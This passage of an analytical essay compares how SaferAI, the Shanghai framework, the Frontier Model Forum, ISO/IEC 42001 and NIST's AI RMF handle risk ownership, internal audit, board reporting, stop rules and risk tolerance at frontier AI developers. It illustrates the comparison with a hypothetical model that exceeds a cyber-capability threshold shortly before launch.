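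NIST is more specific about switching a system off. Manage 2.4 asks organisations to have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and to assign responsibility for doing so. A company that achieves this outcome can tell an auditor who is responsible for shutting a model down, but it may not be able to say who decides to release it.

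The weak point of Manage 2.4 is its trigger, an outcome inconsistent with the intended use. Criminals using a chatbot to write malware would clearly meet it. But if researchers find, a month after release, that a model can plan an attack on a power grid, and nobody has yet misused it, the model may be working exactly as its developer intended. In that case, Manage 2.4 doesn't strictly apply.

### What only the playbook suggests

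The AI RMF has an online companion, the Playbook, with background, suggested actions and questions for each subcategory. It is much more detailed on governance than the Core, but NIST tells organisations that they may borrow "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as they like. The table lists the suggestions closest to risk governance from the Playbook's pages on the *Govern*, *Measure* and *Manage* functions.

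| Subject | What the Playbook suggests | Under |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Separate the management of development from the management of testing | Govern 2.1 |
| Conflicts of interest | Identify them, make them more transparent and prevent them | Govern 2.1 |
| Board | Set up board committees for AI risk management and oversight | Govern 2.3 |
| Challenge | Promote "effective challenge" through the three lines, model audits or red teaming | Govern 4.1 |
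| Speaking up | Protect insiders who report serious problems | Govern 4.1 |
| Release | Write policies for approving, conditionally approving and rejecting a system's design or deployment | Govern 5.2 |
| Assessors | Check that testers and overseers have enough independence, standing and resources | Measure 1.3 |
| Accepted risk | Record which residual risks the company has accepted, transferred or barely reduced | Manage 1.4 |
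| Return to service | Set criteria for redeploying a system after an update | Manage 2.4 |

The board of directors appears only in the Playbook. The nearest phrase in the Core's tables and the text around them is "governing authorities", who can set policies that direct an organisation's mission and risk tolerance. The Playbook suggests that organisations define the roles of several positions, including "boards of directors or advisory committees". It also suggests the board committees in the table, and that organisations consider whether the "board and/or senior management" supported and took part in AI governance. An advisory committee alone would satisfy the first suggestion, and senior management alone would satisfy the last. The suggestions don't cover what directors should hear before a release, who should tell them or how often.

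NIST suggests effective challenge, in which experts question major choices about a system and have "the authority and stature" to change them. SaferAI's chief risk officer can question a decision but, unlike these experts, has no stated power to change it.

But NIST presents effective challenge as a matter of culture, and as an alternative for smaller organisations that find the three lines impractical. The suggested action also lets a company choose the mechanism, so it could use red teaming alone, which finds faults in a model but doesn't necessarily question the executive who wants to release it. The guidance cites the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk management, so its background is partly in banking, as is that of the three lines model.

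The Playbook also applies to the model that can plan an attack on a power grid. NIST lists other situations in which a company may need to deactivate a system, including when the risk exceeds the company's tolerance or the company cannot reduce the risk adequately. If the newly discovered ability raised the model's risk above that tolerance, the company would have a reason to withdraw the model before anyone used it for an attack.

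In its guidance on retiring AI systems, NIST suggests that organisations record who will receive a concern that a system no longer meets their ethical standards. The next suggested question about that person is "Do they have authority to modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI?" A company can answer "no" and still have followed the suggestion in full, but an auditor or a director could then see that the person who hears the concerns has no power to act on them.

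### Profiles

A profile adapts the AI RMF to a particular technology or sector. NIST has published one for generative AI, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Anthony Barrett, wrote another for general-purpose models. Campos and colleagues describe the Berkeley profile as detailed and comprehensive. Profiles are as voluntary as the AI RMF, so a frontier developer can claim to use the AI RMF without using either of them. A suggestion that appears only in a profile therefore doesn't change the recommendations in the Core.

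### The revision

NIST planned to hold a formal review of the AI RMF, with input from the AI community, by 2028. Before that review, the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In late August 2026, a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) on the agency's website still described the revised version as in progress, so version 1.0 remained the version that companies could use. NIST intends to update the Playbook only after it has revised the AI RMF.

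The instruction doesn't affect the outcomes on roles, executive responsibility, risk tolerance, assessors, release or shutdown, because none of them mentions the subjects to be removed. The most exposed part of Govern is its third category, which opens with workforce diversity. Under Govern 3.1, a diverse team informs decisions about AI risk, and NIST's examples of diversity include demographics, disciplines, experience and expertise. If NIST deletes the whole subcategory, the Core will lose one of its few statements about who should inform a risk decision. The Playbook's guidance on Govern 3.1 also suggests letting staff raise concerns "without fear of reprisal", and that could disappear too, though the separate suggestion on protecting whistleblowers is under Govern 4.1. NIST could avoid both losses by removing only the demographic wording.

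Under NIST's numbering scheme, a minor revision of the framework would be version 1.1 and a major one version 2.0, so the version number should give some idea of how much has changed.

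## Who owns a risk and who may challenge the owner

Under ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's Core, a company's head of product could manage all of a model's risks, accept whatever risk remains after safeguards, and receive the auditors' findings on both. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance would also allow this. SaferAI's framework would not, and the Shanghai framework might not.

The table covers seven requirements. "Requires" means that a company could not honestly claim to follow the document without the practice, and "describes" means that the document only reports or lists the practice. The two standards are graded on the three-part test (requires, suggests or allows, silent), and NIST's Playbook counts as a suggestion. The Shanghai column relies on the short summary of version 2.0 by Tse and colleagues, so the full document may still include a practice marked "not in summary".

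| Requirement | SaferAI | Shanghai | Frontier Model Forum | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named senior owner for each risk | Requires | "Accountability lines" only | Describes accountability for decisions, without named owners | Allows | Allows | SaferAI goes further |
| Management risk committee | Describes | Names risk committees | No | Allows | Allows | No clear step further |
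| Chief risk officer who owns no risks | Requires | Not in summary | Describes a separate test team | Silent | Suggests | SaferAI goes further |
| Central risk function | Describes | Not in summary | No | Allows | Suggests | No step further |
| Internal audit reporting to the board | Only if the company chooses internal auditors | Not in summary | No | Requires audits, silent on the board | Suggests | ISO goes further on audits, SaferAI on the reporting line |
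| Outside audit | Requires for tests and model security | Companion requires it for the strongest open-weight models | Describes | Allows | Allows | SaferAI goes further, the companion in part |
| Protected reporting by staff | Requires | Not in summary | No | Suggests | Suggests | SaferAI goes slightly further |

### Owners and committees

Both standards call for a company to allocate responsibilities, and a company could meet both with an organisation chart that assigns biological risk to "the safety team". Campos and colleagues would not accept this, because they want one person to own each risk. Having a single owner solves a problem Jonas Schuett described in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), which is that many companies leave it unclear whether AI risk belongs to the researchers and engineers or to a governance team.

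SaferAI's framework clearly requires a named risk owner, but it is less clear that the owner must be senior. The governance section refers to senior managers, while the risk register requires only an "individual within the organization". A company could therefore name a security engineer who has no budget and cannot delay a launch.

Open-weight models make risk ownership harder, because a developer cannot control what others do with a modified copy. According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice treats a company that modifies a model as its provider if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. After smaller changes, the original developer presumably remains the provider, although it may never learn that the copy exists. The developer's risk owner can answer for the decision to publish the model and for the tests behind it, but can't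 manage the risk day to day, which SaferAI's definition expects of a risk owner.

The case for a management risk committee is weaker. Campos and colleagues introduce the committee and risk owners in the same sentence, as best practice from other industries, but of the two, their executive summary and register mention only the owners. The summary of the Shanghai framework mentions risk committees but doesn't say who sits on them, so the members could all come from the product team. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the "designated management" that accepts residual risk could already be a committee.

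Deciding by committee can also weaken some of the accountability that comes from naming a risk owner. If five owners vote to accept a 3% risk of theft, the owner of that risk can later say that the committee decided. Minutes that record each member's position would reduce this problem, but none of the documents calls for them.

### The risk officer and her staff

SaferAI's clearest addition on who may challenge a risk owner is its rule that the chief risk officer must not own risks. ISO/IEC 42001 requires auditors, but not executives, to be objective. NIST's Playbook and the Forum raise the idea of separating testing from development but do not require it. SaferAI requires separation at the executive level, which matters because a separate test team may still report to the person who owns the risk.

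The officer's reporting line is still unsettled. The executive summary by Campos and colleagues gives the power to "challenge decision-making" to the audit function, which is better protected, but auditors usually get involved after the decision, to test whether the process worked. The framework doesn't guarantee that, in the week before a launch, anyone inside the company is both involved in the decision and independent of the person making it.

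None of the three frameworks requires a central risk function, though the standards suggest or allow one. ISO's guidance lists risk management among the areas for which a company might assign roles, and NIST's Playbook suggests the three lines model, whose second line is a central risk function. A company could therefore follow SaferAI's framework with a chief risk officer who has no staff. She would depend on the risk owners for every test result and would struggle to challenge them, even if her position were independent.

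### Auditors inside and outside the company

ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits at planned intervals but has the findings reported to "relevant managers". SaferAI has them reported to the board's audit committee but lets a company use external auditors instead of internal ones. A company that combined ISO's audit requirement with SaferAI's reporting line would have to carry out internal audits, and its managers could not keep the findings from the board. Neither the Forum's guidance nor the companion to the Shanghai framework contains either provision.

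SaferAI goes further than NIST's Core and ISO/IEC 42001 by requiring outsiders to check the developer's evaluation protocols and security level. An audit of the company's whole risk management remains optional. NIST's Core lets a company choose internal experts over independent assessors, and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require certification.

A certificate does bring in an outsider with a broader view. The certifier examines roles, records and reviews, and returns periodically, but does not have to test a model. SaferAI's outsiders check measurements and may never see the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. A developer would need both kinds of outsider to cover the tests and the decision. The companion comes closest to covering both, with its third-party audit for the strongest open-weight models. Tse and colleagues also call full auditor access before release a useful practice,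 but do not require it.

### Staff who report a problem

SaferAI treats anonymous reporting as a key feature of the culture it wants, so a company without a process for it could hardly claim to follow the framework. ISO/IEC 42001 has only an optional control for reporting concerns, though its guidance and NIST's Playbook both suggest protecting people who speak up. SaferAI therefore goes only slightly further on paper.

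A company setting up a reporting channel would still learn more from ISO's guidance, which covers who should receive and investigate the reports.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 has that the frameworks lack

Besides scheduled audits, ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company that breaks its own procedures to correct the failure and deal with its consequences (clause 10.2). The company must also look for the cause, consider whether the same failure could occur elsewhere, act if necessary to prevent a repeat, check whether the action worked, and keep records.

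If auditors discover that a developer finished its biology tests two days after releasing a model, clause 10.2 requires more than the completed tests. The company must also find out why the release went ahead, perhaps because the launch calendar had no step for the test results, and review whether its fix worked. SaferAI's register has an action plan for each risk, such as model theft, but no obvious place for a failure of process like a late test. None of the three frameworks contains a similar cycle for failures of process.

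The company decides how much action is appropriate, so it might do no more than remind staff of the procedures. A certifier could question that decision at the next visit. The standard is also a limited guide to what the procedures should contain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that it mainly addresses narrow AI systems, which are built for particular tasks. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test its procedures required without noticing that none of them checked whether the model would help users with pathogens.

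### How internal audit would work at a frontier developer

Schuett argued for internal audit in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), partly because dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed. In a design study, Gomez and colleagues worked out what such a function would involve, but they don't report a trial of it at any developer.

A charter sets out internal audit's mandate and authority, and a chief audit executive runs the function. Under the professional standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a global association, auditors should have unrestricted access to the data, systems and people they need.

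The chief audit executive reports to the board or its audit committee. The auditors are separate from the product and safety teams, and their incentives must not depend on developing or deploying models. That condition may be hard to meet in a company that pays staff partly in shares, since a successful launch would raise the value of the auditors' shares.

Expertise is harder to arrange. Employees know the systems and work inside the company's existing security, but outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. Auditors recruited from the safety team may have to examine controls they helped design, so they need a cooling-off period first. An outside firm has practised methods and can start quickly, but it may know less about the technology and would need access to sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping the chief audit executive as an employee who brings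 in specialists for particular audits.

They sort the information auditors might need into four kinds:

| Information | Examples | Security risk | What auditors lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, safety policies | Low | The basis for planning audits and judging oversight |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation, test methods | Moderate | The means to judge whether controls are well designed |
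| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Medium to high | Evidence of whether people follow the procedures |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, test results | Highest | Direct checks on the model and many checks on its security |

An audit of who owns risks and who may challenge the owners mainly needs information about an organization's structure and operations. The usual security objection, that auditors might leak model weights, is therefore weak here. Interviews and incident records are still sensitive because they show where staff bypass controls.

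Companies can limit technical auditors' access without refusing it. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, access to the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models, but capped how much Apollo could request and for how long. Auditors who can't see enough should offer only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion than the "reasonable assurance" that sufficient evidence supports. Boards should check which level of assurance an audit report provides.

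An audit can cover the model, the systems around it, and governance. An audit of the model can show whether safeguards block dangerous answers, but not whether a thief could copy the weights. An audit of the surrounding systems can show whether staff would notice a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. A governance audit can show that the right people made a decision, even if the test results they used were wrong.

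Gomez and colleagues describe five stages, using invented figures for a catastrophic cyberattack by outside users:

1. The auditors study the company's strategy, its appetite for risk and its public commitments, using board papers and the safety policy.
2. They rank its risks by likelihood and impact. The cyberattack scores 15 and is rising, while misuse of an unreleased model by staff scores 8.
3. They trace how the attack could happen and list the controls along the way, such as tests of hacking ability, filters on the model's output, monitoring, incident response and the decision to deploy.
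4. The chief audit executive proposes a plan, which the board or a committee approves. The sample plan gives 100 days to the hacking tests, 100 to the filters and 80 to incident response.
5. The auditors examine whether each control is well designed and works in practice. They report to management and the board, and then follow up on the repairs.

In the auditors' sample finding, the company deleted parts of the conversation logs on its normal schedule before investigators could study an incident. The auditors recommend keeping flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days. Management responds with a deadline, and the report names an owner for the fix.

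The list of controls includes the decision to deploy, but the sample plan omits it. Although the plan is just an illustration, it shows how ranking by risk can leave governance out. A board that approved the plan unchanged would learn how well the filters work, but not whether the executive who released the model had read the results. Because Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest kind, a developer could add one every year at little cost.

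Auditors in most industries examine high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues think a frontier developer needs to update its yearly audit plan regularly. They also suggest unscheduled reviews lasting six to eight weeks when something goes wrong, such as a release without the required safety sign-off. ISO/IEC 42001 would let the developer set a longer interval between audits.

### The case against separate lines

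Separating a risk's owner from the people who challenge her can weaken ownership. If the vice-president for security knows that a risk team will read her plan and auditors will test it, she may check it less carefully herself. If criminals then steal the model, she can say that nobody objected to it. Gomez and colleagues see a similar danger when internal and outside auditors share the work, because each group may assume the other will handle a finding.

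In SaferAI's framework, the chief risk officer is accountable for the risk management process but not for the risks themselves, so she does not become the owner of a risk by failing to object to it. This separation works only if the company records who accepted the risk and who objected.

The lines can also become a formality. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* warns that senior management can capture the auditors. Reporting to the board offers little protection if the founder who runs the company also controls the board, because unwelcome findings about the founder would go to the founder. Visible outside specialists make it harder to suppress a finding quietly. But the company chooses and pays them, and a firm that also sells it consultancy has a reason to go easy on it.

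Internal auditors' lack of technical knowledge may be the most serious difficulty. According to Schuett's article, the value of internal audit depends on whether individual auditors can recognise ineffective practices. The people most able to see that a biology test is too easy often work on the team that wrote it, and their knowledge becomes more dated during the cooling-off period that restores their independence. An auditor without that knowledge can confirm that someone ran the test and signed the form, which may falsely reassure the directors.

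Pairing an audit specialist with a technical expert who has never worked for the developer would help, but few such experts exist. The shortage matters less for audits of who owns a risk and who may challenge the owner, because an ordinary auditor can find out whether the risk officer objected and what happened next.

Audits can also take longer than the gap between model releases. If the 100 days for hacking tests in the sample plan are working days, one auditor would need about 20 weeks, while major releases come roughly every 110 days, or just under 16 weeks. Four auditors could finish in five weeks, but they would also take up the time of the engineers they interview. This is a good reason to audit the testing process, which changes more slowly than the models.

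### Evidence from other industries

Gomez and colleagues note that the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach, but still left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which attackers used. They also cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, which found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures, and link these failures to fatal incidents. One of their two sources for the Boeing example concerns the in-flight incident of January 2024, in which nobody died, so the link to the fatal crashes is less direct than their wording implies.

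Both cases support the conclusion that documents alone are poor evidence of safety, but not the broader claim that formal structures do not stop disasters. At Boeing, auditors found the problem once they examined how people worked. Neither case compares companies that separate ownership from challenge with similar companies that don't, so the cases cannot show how much separation reduces risk.

The experience of the British bank Monzo is more encouraging, because it shows that a young technology company can build an internal audit function in steps. Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with outside specialists, and had a largely in-house function by 2024. However, it had no model weights to protect and could recruit from a large pool of bank auditors. Gomez and colleagues also cite surveys in which people trust outside assurance more, but trust is a poor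 measure of whether auditors find faults, and one of the surveys comes from BSI, which sells certification.

There is little evidence from frontier AI itself on how well it works to separate risk owners from those who challenge them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found internal audit almost entirely absent from the policies of twelve companies, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* left governance out to keep its scope manageable. The case for separation therefore rests mostly on removing a conflict of interest. That is a strong reason to stop people judging their own decisions, but it doesn't guarantee that others will judge them well.

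The Equifax case also shows the limits of SaferAI's additions. A named risk owner and a risk officer might have argued over the unpatched software and recorded their disagreement, but someone also needed to check a month later whether the company had installed the patches. ISO/IEC 42001 requires that check when a company has broken its own rules. A frontier developer that adopted only SaferAI's framework would have to add it.

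## What reaches the board and who decides

A chief risk officer can object to a model's release, and an auditor can later confirm that she was right, but someone else decides whether to release it, often close to a launch date. The five documents differ on who decides and whom that person must tell. A hypothetical case makes these differences easier to see.

### A test result two weeks before launch

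A developer plans to launch a model on 15 June and will host it on its own servers. On 1 June, its testers report that the model completed 12 of 20 simulated network break-ins without human help, which is above the company's threshold of 10. Under the company's rules, a model that crosses this threshold needs filters that stop 99% of expert testers' attempts to get help with an attack, but this model's filters stop 94%.

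The company has also set a risk tolerance. The chance that its models enable a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage must stay below 1% a year, and its analysts estimate 1.5% with the current filters. Engineers need six weeks to improve the filters. The head of product wants to launch on time and upgrade them in July. The vice-president for security, who owns the cyber risk, is willing to accept this, but the chief risk officer is not. The board next meets on 10 July.

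The table shows what would happen if the company followed only one of the documents. "Silent" means the text has no answer. The Shanghai row relies on the companion by Tse and colleagues, so the framework itself may contain more.

| Document | Who must be told? | Who decides on the launch? | Who may accept the remaining risk? | Must work stop? | Who may reverse the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
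| SaferAI | Any employee can consult the risk register; silent on when the board hears | Senior management; silent on which person | Nobody, if it exceeds the tolerance; otherwise silent | Yes, until the filters reach 99% | Silent |
| Shanghai (companion) | Silent | Someone must authorise it; silent on who | Silent | Launch waits for stronger safeguards; development may continue | Silent |
| Frontier Model Forum | Silent | Silent | Silent | The company restricts or pauses work, in a form it chooses | Silent |
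| ISO/IEC 42001 | Silent on single events | Silent | "Designated management" | Silent | Silent |
| NIST | Silent; the company documents its own lines of communication | Silent; executives take responsibility | Nobody, if it exceeds the tolerance; otherwise silent | Yes, if someone judges the risk unacceptable | Silent before launch; afterwards, whoever is responsible for switching the system off |

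SaferAI's framework gives the clearest answer. The filters are a control that has missed its target, so development must stop, and the framework has no procedure for waiving the rule. The rule halts "development" whichever safeguard falls short. That is sensible when security is weak, because a thief could steal a half-trained model. But weak filters matter mainly once outsiders can use the model, so the company could argue that it only has to delay the launch and may continue training. The framework does not settle whether that reading is right.

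The head of product would also do better to ask for a larger share of the company's risk budget than for a waiver. Suppose the 1% for cyberattacks is part of a 2% total for all harms of that size, and the company has used little of the share for biology. Moving 0.6 percentage points from biology to cyber would raise the cyber limit to 1.6%, above the 1.5% estimate, without any improvement to the filters. Campos and colleagues want expert input to guide the allocation, but they also want it to reflect each capability's expected benefits and the company's strategic priorities, and both of these would help the head of product. They don't specify who approves a transfer, or whether a company may make one after it has seen a bad test result.

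If the company holds the launch, someone has to confirm in July that the new filters work. SaferAI requires outside audits of security against theft, but not of filters. The outsiders who vet the tests could check the 99% figure, though the company could end the hold based on its own test before they do.

The board might hear nothing until 10 July. This would do little harm if the hold were still in force, but if management had transferred part of the risk budget on 3 June, the model would already have been public for 25 days.

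Under the Shanghai framework, the model would probably be in the yellow zone, although the developer makes that classification itself. Tse and colleagues treat yellow-zone risks as tolerable only once mitigation measures are in place, and they recommend repeating risk-reduction measures until the risk is acceptable. So the launch would have to wait even if someone were willing to authorise it. If the evaluators decided the model had crossed the red line for cyber offence, the company would suspend the release until a re-evaluation, but the companion does not assign it to anyone.

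If the company planned to publish the model's weights, raising the add-on filters' success rate from 94% to 99% would hardly matter, because anyone who downloads the weights can switch the filters off. Tse and colleagues value such filters mainly for preventing accidental misuse and deterring unsophisticated attackers. They regard removing hazardous content from the training data as one of the most durable defences available, but by 1 June it would be too late for that. For an open-weight model, the decision that most affects this risk may therefore come months before the launch meeting, when the company chooses its training data.

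The Frontier Model Forum's guidance also favours a delay, but it leaves the head of product more room to argue for launching. Under its 2024 brief, companies take "appropriate action" until they have effective safeguards. He could argue that 94% is effective, or that launching to paying customers first is an appropriate restriction. If the company uses a moving baseline, he could add that a rival's model already has the same abilities. The company would still be following the guidance if the chief risk officer disputed all of this and lost without any director learning of the disagreement.

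ISO/IEC 42001 would let the head of product accept the 1.5% risk himself if the company had designated him to do so. Accepting it would be harder if the company had selected the standard's control on deployment and made the 99% target a requirement in its deployment plan. Launching on 15 June would then breach that plan, and the company would have to correct the failure and look for the cause. So the standard can hold a company to its own stop rule. But an auditor might not discover the breach until months later, and an executive with authority over the plan could lower the target before the launch.

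A launch at 1.5% would not meet NIST's outcome on residual risk. But NIST's outcome on executive responsibility would not require the head of product to tell the executives about the test. The company could meet that outcome if its chief executive accepted responsibility for every launch, even without knowing about this one.

Of the five, only NIST provides for reversal, by having organisations assign responsibility for switching a system off. If criminals used the model to break into a hospital network on 25 June, somebody, possibly the head of product, would have the job of shutting it down.

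### The verdicts on board reporting and decision rights

The next table applies the three-part test to six requirements.

| Requirement | SaferAI | Shanghai (summary and companion) | Frontier Model Forum | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | Describes; requires board oversight | Names risk committees, not of the board | No | Silent | Suggests | No step further on the committee; SaferAI goes further on oversight |
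| Regular risk reports to the board | Describes information for the board, no schedule | No | No | Silent | Silent | No clear step further |
| Written rules for proceeding or stopping | Requires | Requires, through zones | Requires, through thresholds | Suggests | Suggests | All three go further |
| Escalation | Requires, when risk levels change | Requires authorisation in the yellow zone | Optional | Suggests, for staff concerns | Allows | SaferAI goes further, Shanghai in part |
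| Binding stop rule | Requires | Requires suspended release in the red zone | Requires a commitment, loosely worded | Silent | Suggests | SaferAI goes further, the others in part |
| Board power of reversal | Silent | No | No | Silent | Allows | No step further |

The three frameworks are strongest on written rules. Both standards let a company decide each release case by case, as long as it has some process. All three frameworks call for the company to state in advance which results will change its plans. In the invented case, the chief risk officer can therefore point to a 99% target that the company chose before anyone knew the score. Without it, she would have to persuade her colleagues that 94% was too low just when they most wanted to disagree.

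SaferAI's stop rule is binding only in that a company that launches anyway can't honestly claim to follow the framework. No outside body enforces the rule, and the company picks the numbers that trigger it. The Forum's rule is weaker because the words "such as" make a pause just one example of an appropriate action. NIST's rule is worded more firmly than the Forum's but has no fixed trigger.

A company could follow any of the five documents and still have its directors learn about the failed target after the launch. SaferAI's requirement for board oversight implies that directors receive some information, but an annual summary would satisfy it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* omits governance. It warns that a short list of problems in an area is not a sign that the area is well developed, and the same caution applies to an area it omits.

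The case for giving a board explicit power to reverse a release is less clear. Most directors are part-time, few could judge a test of hacking ability, and they would rely on the same managers for information. A chief executive might also treat the board's failure to object as approval. Company law generally gives boards authority over management already, so a separate power may seem redundant.

But general authority is of little use to directors who don't know there is a decision to make. It is also much easier to delay a launch than to undo one. If the board withdrew the model on 10 July, it would break the products customers had built on it in the meantime, and the board would face considerable pressure to leave it running.

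A duty to notify directors before launch would therefore be more useful than a power to reverse a launch afterwards. For example, a company could bar the launch of any model that exceeds the company's own limits until the chair of the board's risk committee has received the chief risk officer's written objection and had two working days to respond. The chair would only need to see that the model exceeded a limit the company had set and that the executive responsible for risk processes opposed the launch, so she would not need to understand the break-in test. None of the five documents contains such a rule.

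The chair could read the objection and do nothing, but she could not later claim she hadn't been told. An auditor could also compare the date of the notice with the date of the launch.

### Who should set the risk tolerance

Under all five documents, the company could also change the limit itself. If it raised its tolerance for cyberattacks from 1% to 2% on 3 June, the 1.5% estimate would be acceptable and the original 99% target would be stricter than necessary.

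*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* puts the criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before anyone identifies or analyses a risk. Evaluation later compares the results with those criteria. A company that changes its tolerance after a test reverses this order, and the tolerance then only reflects what the company was going to do anyway.

The paper also contrasts two definitions of risk. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Under the first definition, the head of product can weigh the revenue from an early launch against the extra half a percentage point of risk. Under the second, the revenue doesn't affect the risk, because it doesn't make an attack on a hospital any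 less likely. The paper gives priority to the safety definition for frontier AI.

They take a similar view of accepting residual risk. They use the term "mitigation" instead of "treatment", the term in standards such as ISO 31000, to exclude options that don't reduce harm. Treatment can include accepting a risk or transferring it to someone else, such as an insurer. In the invented case, the head of product's signature under ISO/IEC 42001 would complete the paperwork but leave the chance of an attack at 1.5%.

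The argument so far supports setting the tolerance early and basing it on harm, which a conscientious company could do alone. There are two stronger reasons to have a regulator set it, as Campos and colleagues favor in principle.

The people who would suffer most from a major cyberattack, such as a hospital's patients, have no say in the company's decision. Companies can consult the public, but they choose whom to ask and what to do with the answers. A democratic regulator would at least give patients an indirect say.

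The other reason is that the tolerance is supposed to cover the combined risk from all AI systems, which no single company controls. If each of the twelve developers on METR's list kept its own risk of a $500 million attack to 1% a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 11% a year. To keep the combined risk at 1%, each developer could contribute only about 0.08%. The true combined figure is probably lower than 11%, because the risks overlap: an attacker who can use one model may not need another. But a company can't work out its fair share without knowing what the others are doing, and it can't make them keep to theirs.

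Campos and colleagues add that without a defined tolerance, risk can keep rising as capabilities improve and safeguards become less adequate. A company under competitive pressure might likewise let its tolerance rise gradually with each launch.

The main argument for leaving the decision to companies is that a regulator could not yet enforce a numerical risk limit. Aviation is the usual model, and Campos and colleagues calculate that its limit on catastrophic failures amounts to one in 114,155 years of continuous flight. Engineers can test parts and count flight hours, but nobody can count comparable events for AI-enabled cyberattacks, and the 1.5% estimate in the example could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The Frontier Model Forum notes that safety policies, unlike traditional risk management, must prepare for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged. A regulator would face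 the same difficulty with less access to the models.

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, are more hopeful about borrowing from older industries. They credit risk management frameworks with making nuclear energy and aviation so safe, and they compare such frameworks across safety-critical technologies to find shared features that AI could adopt. The comparison is encouraging about the general approach but does not solve the problem of measurement. Nuclear regulation is a mixed precedent here, since the US had been running commercial reactors for about 25 years by 1983, the date of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work that Campos and colleagues cite as an example of quantitative limits.

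A regulator could instead start with a safety goal that contains no probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life". For the invented case, a similar goal might be that no single safeguard's failure is enough to give an attacker working help with a major break-in. If the filters were the only barrier, the model would fail this goal at both 94% and 99%. The company would have to add a safeguard independent of the filters, such as checks on who may use the model for security work. An inspector could verify this by looking at how the safeguards fit together, without relying on anyone's estimate of the yearly risk.

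Such a goal is cruder than a numerical tolerance. It doesn't distinguish between a good second barrier and a token one, so regulators would still need tests. But it would be harder to adjust two weeks before a launch.

It is harder to say which regulator should decide. A hosted model may have users in a hundred countries, and one country's limit would protect people elsewhere only incidentally. Developers could also move to places with looser rules, so some people want governments to act together. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign the organisation helped launch in September 2025 to ask governments to coordinate on enforceable limits. It also reports on a closed-door session in Athens, where 76 experts from 16 countries, including some from frontier AI companies, discussed which risks are unacceptable.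 According to Tse and colleagues, a UN scientific panel on AI has argued that shared and standardised thresholds are urgently needed.

Agreement of this kind first requires a common vocabulary. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) argues that regulators, businesses and researchers can cooperate on assessment and reporting only if they understand the risks fairly consistently, but existing frameworks classify them along different dimensions. International red lines would also leave much undecided. Even under a ban on models that enable attacks on power grids, the developer in the example would still have to judge whether 94% was good enough.

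The most workable arrangement is probably for regulators to set an outer limit on risk and for companies to decide how to stay within it. SaferAI's framework suits this arrangement well, because a company with a fixed tolerance can still choose between a less capable model and stronger safeguards. The company could also adopt a stricter tolerance, but it could not loosen the regulators' limit to meet a launch date.

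Until a regulator sets that limit, companies will keep setting their own, and the board is the best available substitute for a regulator inside the company. Directors could approve the tolerance once a year, approve any transfer between categories of risk, and require that a new tolerance apply only to models the company has not yet tested. This would stop the head of product from changing the limit by himself, but it would not give the patients a say, because the board's duties are mainly to the company.

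### Whether a general standard could contain such rules

A defender of ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework could object that the comparison is unfair because both documents are for organisations of every size. A four-person firm that sells a tool for sorting invoices has no risk committee, and a rule that halts development when a control misses its target would be excessive if the worst outcome were a misfiled invoice. On this view, the documents omit boards and stop rules because they have to suit every organisation.

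This is largely right about board structures. ISO/IEC 42001 should not require every user to set up a board committee, and a company can reasonably expect a general standard to leave such choices to company law.

It is less convincing about reporting and stopping. NIST wrote for organisations of every size and still included a rule that work should stop when a system presents unacceptable risk. The invoice firm can easily follow that rule, because it will probably never have such a risk. ISO/IEC 42001 also adapts to different organisations by letting a company exclude an Annex A control if it records a justification. A control could require whoever accepts a risk above the organisation's own criteria to report it to the governing body, where there is one. The invoice firm could justify excluding that control in a sentence, but a frontier developer would have to explain to a certifier why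 its directors did not need to know about such risks.

The standard already defines "governing body", and such a control could use that definition. The control would not dictate how many directors sit on a committee or how often they meet.

Detailed rules also fit better in a product-specific standard than in a general one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes risk management standards as working at several levels, from the general principles of ISO 31000 to standards for particular products, such as ISO 14971 for medical devices. A pacemaker manufacturer can therefore follow general principles and also meet requirements that would make no sense for a furniture company. Frontier AI has no equivalent of ISO 14971, and the three frameworks are the nearest thing to one.

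The objection therefore doesn't excuse the frameworks. SaferAI, Concordia AI and the Forum all write for the few developers of the most capable models, so they don't have to allow for the invoice firm. The size of their audience didn't prevent them from stating who must tell the board that a model has missed its safety target, and by when.

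## How far developers' published policies contain these requirements

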